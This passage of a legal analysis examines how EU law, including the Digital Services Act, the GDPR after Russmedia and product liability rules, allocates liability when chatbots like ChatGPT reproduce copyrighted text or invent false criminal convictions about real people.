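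The court rejected OpenAI's argument that the users were responsible for these outputs. OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, while the prompts were simple and did not dictate any content. Triggering a copy with a prompt did not make the user the one who copied. The court also refused OpenAI's request to limit its liability as courts had done for search engines and platforms, because OpenAI was responsible for the content of its models and so was not comparable to a hosting platform operator.

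That comparison concerned who communicates a work to the public under copyright law, not Article 6 of the DSA. But the court's reasoning supports the view that a chatbot user does not normally provide the chatbot's output. The court also accepted that control might pass to a user who provokes an output, which would help an AI provider when the user dictates an accusation and the chatbot only polishes it. It is unclear where provocation begins. GEMA's lawyers had put some of their questions to custom versions of ChatGPT that they had instructed to act as experts who could reproduce lyrics in full, and the court still regarded the prompts as simple. An appeal is pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court (6 U 3662/25 e).

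The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice, Like Company v Google (C-250/25), also concerns copying. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, says that Google trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. At the hearing on 10 March 2026, a judge asked Google's lawyers about the risk that a model memorises text. One of them answered that Gemini "constructs text probabilistically", according to Hong, a reporter for Courthouse News. That answer suits a defence against copying but would weaken a claim to the hosting exemption, because the more the system constructs its own text, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided it.

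In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union to reject the questions about training as inadmissible, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He also concluded that a chatbot that retrieves and reuses press articles in real time can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, says this can happen when the chatbot's answers let readers skip the article or when its retrieval gets past a paywall, but that facts remain free for anyone to use.

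*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) does not bind the Court, and its legal framework includes two copyright directives and Hungarian law but not the DSA. A judgment against Google would strengthen the case for treating a chatbot's answers as the provider's own acts, but the Court would not have to decide whether the hosting exemption covers those answers. The case was still under deliberation in late November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

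## What search-engine status and the loss of the exemption mean for AI liability

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

While German courts were ruling on single answers, the European Commission classified the whole of ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category with extra duties under the DSA. It announced the designation on 31 August 2026 in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. No generative AI service had been in that category before, according to *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

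Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject, and that "returns results in any format" in which related information can be found. A list of links fits this definition, and a written summary can too. Bassini and Palumbo report in their Verfassungsblog article that Botero Arcila (2023) used this wording in *Is it a Platform?* to argue that some language models could count as search engines. Under Recital 119 of the AI Act, which Lorente and Gardhouse cite, a chatbot may also count as a search engine if it searches the web and combines the results into one answer.

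The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT search, up from 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*.

By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, mental health, fundamental rights and elections. It also needs an independent compliance function and a yearly outside audit. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI, and that the company must publish a repository of the advertisements it shows. Fines can reach 6% of global turnover.

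It is less clear how far these duties cover ordinary conversation. ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and the 159.1 million figure includes only users of the search function. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* cites a Politico report that the designation does not cover most conversations. On that reading, a request for the names of local election candidates would fall under the new duties, but a chat about whom to vote for might not. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA for the European Parliament, objected that emotional dependency and manipulative design would then fall outside the act's strictest rules.

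Vermeulen and Lemoine are more optimistic. The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess the service together with its "related systems", which could include the chat function. This reading seems better for a product in which the same model writes both kinds of answer, but the Commission has not yet shown whether it agrees.

### Would a platform label have shielded OpenAI?

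The Next Web also claimed that the Commission's other option, designating ChatGPT as a very large online *platform*, would have given OpenAI a liability shield. Platforms have a safe harbour for what users upload, so the label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were third-party material.

Designation under the DSA is separate from the liability exemptions. Designation adds duties to a service because of its size, while the exemptions in Articles 4 to 6 depend on what a company does with a particular piece of information. The clothing retailer Zalando, for example, is a designated platform because other sellers trade on its site. It may be a host for those sellers' listings, but the designation does not make it a host for descriptions of its own stock.

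The claim has a basis in the definitions. Under Recital 13, an online platform is a host that also spreads its users' information to the public, so to classify ChatGPT as one, the Commission would have had to find that it hosts something. OpenAI could have quoted that finding in court. It would have helped with material that users supply, such as the instructions for a custom GPT, but Recital 18 would still have excluded OpenAI's own information from the exemption.

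The search-engine label raises much the same problem, because Article 3(j) also begins with the words "an intermediary service". Bassini points out in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* (Il Sole 24 Ore) that an intermediary is supposed to be essentially neutral towards content that others produce, while ChatGPT seems to create most of its output. If a label could make a model's sentences count as third-party material, the Commission's search-engine label might do so too.

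A Commission source explained the choice in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, saying that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct users to websites. The source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

### The missing exemption for search engines

The DSA has no liability exemption specifically for search engines, so OpenAI cannot claim one on the basis of its new status alone. Article 3(g) lists mere conduit, caching and hosting as the intermediary services. Article 3(j) calls a search engine an intermediary service without placing it in any of these three groups. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) note in *The EU Digital Services Act* that the text does not settle whether search is a fourth category, and therefore whether a search engine can use any of the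 exemptions.

During the negotiations, the Council of the EU proposed giving search engines the caching exemption, but the final text left this out, so the gap was not an oversight. Lorente and Gardhouse infer that lawmakers wanted search engines to fit an existing category, and they choose hosting because search engines store users' queries. The omission could equally mean that the negotiators failed to agree and left the question to the courts.

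Neither solution would do much to protect a provider from liability for a false statement its chatbot invented, because the provider's system wrote it. If search engines counted as hosts, they would also have to run a mechanism for reporting illegal content. A company could then have to give a victim a way to complain about an answer without being exempt from liability for it.

### A false fraud conviction under national law

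Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot whether to hire a particular builder, and the answer includes a made-up fraud conviction. The homeowner hires someone else in February. The builder hears about the answer in March and sends the AI provider a clean court record. What can the builder claim?

The builder's most direct claim is for defamation or its equivalent in national law. He must show that the statement is about him, that it reached someone else and that it harms his reputation. In Germany he can get an injunction without proving fault, and the company would have to prove the conviction, as xAI had to prove its claim about Campact. Damages are harder to get because German law normally requires at least negligence and a loss caused by the statement. The builder would need evidence from the homeowner that the chatbot's answer lost him the job.

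Binns and Edwards describe a different balance in English law, which has kept the older EU exemptions after Brexit. A libel claimant does not have to prove intention, but since 2013 has had to show serious harm. A company could argue that nobody believes a chatbot, especially one with many warnings. Binns and Edwards doubt that this argument would always succeed, because people pay for these systems and companies build them into trusted services. Readers also may not know that a chatbot wrote the text.

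A hosting exemption would matter most for the February contract. If the exemption applied, the company would owe no damages for a loss that occurred before it knew of the false statement, provided it then acted quickly. The builder could still obtain an injunction. Without the exemption, he could claim for the February loss, but in a fault-based system the company could argue that it had taken reasonable care. Whether the company had been notified may therefore matter even when the DSA's notice rule does not apply.

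The practical limits are at least as serious. Chatbot answers are usually private and vary between users, so the builder may never learn how many customers saw the accusation. He probably also cares more about stopping it than about winning modest damages.

### Data protection after Russmedia

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is better suited to stopping the accusation. It requires companies that decide why and how to process personal data, known as controllers, to keep the data accurate, and it lets people demand correction or erasure. To get a correction, the builder must show that the information concerns him, that it is wrong and that the company is a controller. He does not need to prove fault, lost business or that anyone else read the answer. To get compensation, he must also prove that a breach of the GDPR caused him damage.

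A hosting exemption would probably change nothing here because of Russmedia, a case the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises in its press release *Data protection* (2025). In 2018, an unidentified person used a Romanian marketplace to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her request, but copies stayed up on other sites. A first court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court ruled for the operator on the ground that it was only a host.

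On 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice held that the operator was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement. Before publication, the operator had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data and check that the advertiser was the person concerned or had that person's explicit consent. It could not use the hosting exemption to avoid these obligations.

An AI provider seems to be in a weaker position than Russmedia, which had not written the advertisement. But the judgment leaves some questions about chatbots open, because it concerned published advertisements and the GDPR's special category of sensitive data, which covers matters such as a person's sex life. Criminal convictions fall under a separate article, so the duty to check before publication may not apply in the builder's case.

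The Court was also interpreting the old E-Commerce Directive, which excluded data protection from its scope, as Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* explains. The DSA, by contrast, only applies "without prejudice" to data protection law. This difference in wording probably does not help AI providers, because Recital 10 of the DSA leaves the protection of personal data solely to the EU's data protection rules. However, Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) notes that some lawyers are already reading the judgment broadly and others narrowly.

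Critics dislike that Russmedia lets claimants choose which rules apply. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe’s Rules for Online Speech* gives the example of a false post about a politician. If she complains of defamation, the host can use the DSA's notice and takedown process, which gives the person who posted it some protection. If she calls the same post a data protection breach, she can argue that the host has no immunity and must filter uploads. This is a real concern for social networks, where removing a post silences a user. The concern is weaker when a chatbot invents a criminal conviction, because no user wrote the claim, although broad filtering could still keep accurate information from readers.

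Correcting a language model is also technically difficult. Binns and Edwards describe the case of Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate who discovered that ChatGPT's answers described him as dead. He asked for erasure, and OpenAI reportedly responded by filtering his name. Hanff considered this inadequate and demanded that the company delete its models, which it does not seem to have done. A filter on the builder's name could miss a question about "the builder at 12 Mill Street" and block correct answers about other people with the same name.

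Whether the right to erasure applies to the model itself is disputed. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models store only fragments of words and abstract numbers, not personal data. Binns and Edwards reply that encrypted files also look meaningless until someone decodes them, and that researchers have located particular facts inside a model. Their reply is convincing for people who appear often in the training data. It is weaker for an obscure builder, because the model may hold no record of a conviction and generate one only when someone asks.

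The GDPR also protects only living people. The builder can rely on it if he trades under his own name, but a construction company generally could not, nor could the publishers in the Munich case.

### Product liability and the gaps in AI law

A claim under the new Product Liability Directive (2024) would fail for the simpler reason that the Directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An older version of a chatbot falls under the previous rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. For products it covers, the Directive makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, and it expressly includes software, including software that people use online.

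A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, although courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume some of these points in difficult cases. The damage must be death, personal injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for things used only for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Damage to reputation does not count, nor does a lost contract on its own. The builder would have a more promising claim if he had asked a chatbot how much weight a scaffold could bear and broken his leg when the scaffold collapsed. Even then, the company could cite a recital under which information is not itself a product.

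A hosting exemption has little to do with this type of claim, which concerns a defect in the company's own software.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make ordinary fault claims easier as well. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output, and it would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems. The presumption might have helped the builder show that careless testing led to the false conviction, but he would still have needed a claim under national law. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

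That leaves the AI Act, under which anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. The builder could complain, and a regulator might order changes to the system, but the Act gives him no claim for damages and contains no general ban on false statements about people. It also leaves the DSA's liability exemptions unchanged.

Article 54 of the DSA gives recipients of a service a right to seek compensation for breaches of the Act, and ChatGPT's designation gives OpenAI more duties that it could breach. But a builder who has never used ChatGPT may not count as a recipient. He would also have to show that a particular breach, such as a failure to reduce a known risk, caused him to lose the contract.

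### When one company builds the model and another deploys it

So far the AI provider has also been the developer. But a directory of local tradespeople might run a chatbot on its website using another company's model, and the chatbot might generate the false claim that the builder has a conviction.

The directory is the obvious first defendant in a defamation claim because it presents the answer to the public under its own name. The Hamburg court relied on a similar fact when it held xAI responsible as the operator of Grok's account. The directory may also have caused the error if it instructed the chatbot to list each builder's criminal record or supplied a badly organised database. If the model invented the conviction despite sensible instructions, the builder has a better argument against the developer, but he may need technical evidence to prove it. The Munich copyright ruling against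 OpenAI gives him some support because the court relied on OpenAI's training and design of its models.

Under the GDPR, a company is responsible for data processing if it determines the purpose and means, and companies can be jointly responsible. Binns and Edwards consider it an open question how responsibility is divided between a model's developer and its business customers. Product liability can extend to the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component, but it does not cover reputational harm.

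As with a custom GPT, the developer might be a host for the directory's files and instructions, but not for the answer. A contract might require one company to reimburse the other, but it would not bind the builder.

### Should AI providers get an exemption in return for duties?

Bassini and Palumbo call their proposed bargain a "stick-and-carrot" approach. The stick is the DSA's duties on risk assessment, transparency and notices, and the carrot is a more favourable liability regime for illegal outputs.

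Bassini and Palumbo's strongest argument is that the DSA could require safeguards that belong in the finished application, such as a warning on the screen or a filter on the answers. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply to general-purpose models before other companies build them into products. Bassini and Palumbo also think that strict liability would be unfair for content that comes from a "black box", and that a lighter regime would help Europe compete, especially its smaller companies.

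Refusing the exemption does not create strict liability, however, since in many countries a claimant would still have to prove fault. The proposed exchange of an exemption for risk duties also became weaker when ChatGPT was designated a search engine four months after the article, because OpenAI now has the duties without any new exemption. The exchange would also be uneven for small companies, which would get the exemption but fall below the threshold for the heaviest duties.

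The first argument for full responsibility is that the AI provider, or the developer behind it, chooses the model, tests it and decides whether the model should answer questions about private individuals without a source. It can therefore prevent some false accusations, while the builder can only react afterwards. Notice and takedown works tolerably well for a social network because the network can delete the post and the victim can sue the person who wrote it. When an AI invents a conviction, there may be no other author to sue, as the Munich court recognised, so an exemption would leave the builder to bear the February loss alone.

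Full responsibility also has drawbacks. A company that faces damages for every false sentence about a person may stop its chatbot from discussing named people at all. A homeowner could then no longer use it to find out that a builder has a fraud conviction. Small companies would have the strongest incentive to restrict their chatbots this way, since they can least afford the lawsuits.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* proposes a duty of care under which providers must anticipate, prevent and answer for foreseeable harms. It also proposes that the EU revive the AI Liability Directive, at least for chatbots. Much would depend on what courts considered foreseeable. A company cannot predict that its chatbot will accuse this particular builder, but it knows that chatbots sometimes invent facts about real people. A court could reasonably expect the company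 to test for such errors, to require a source before the chatbot reports a conviction, and to act on the builder's complaint in March.
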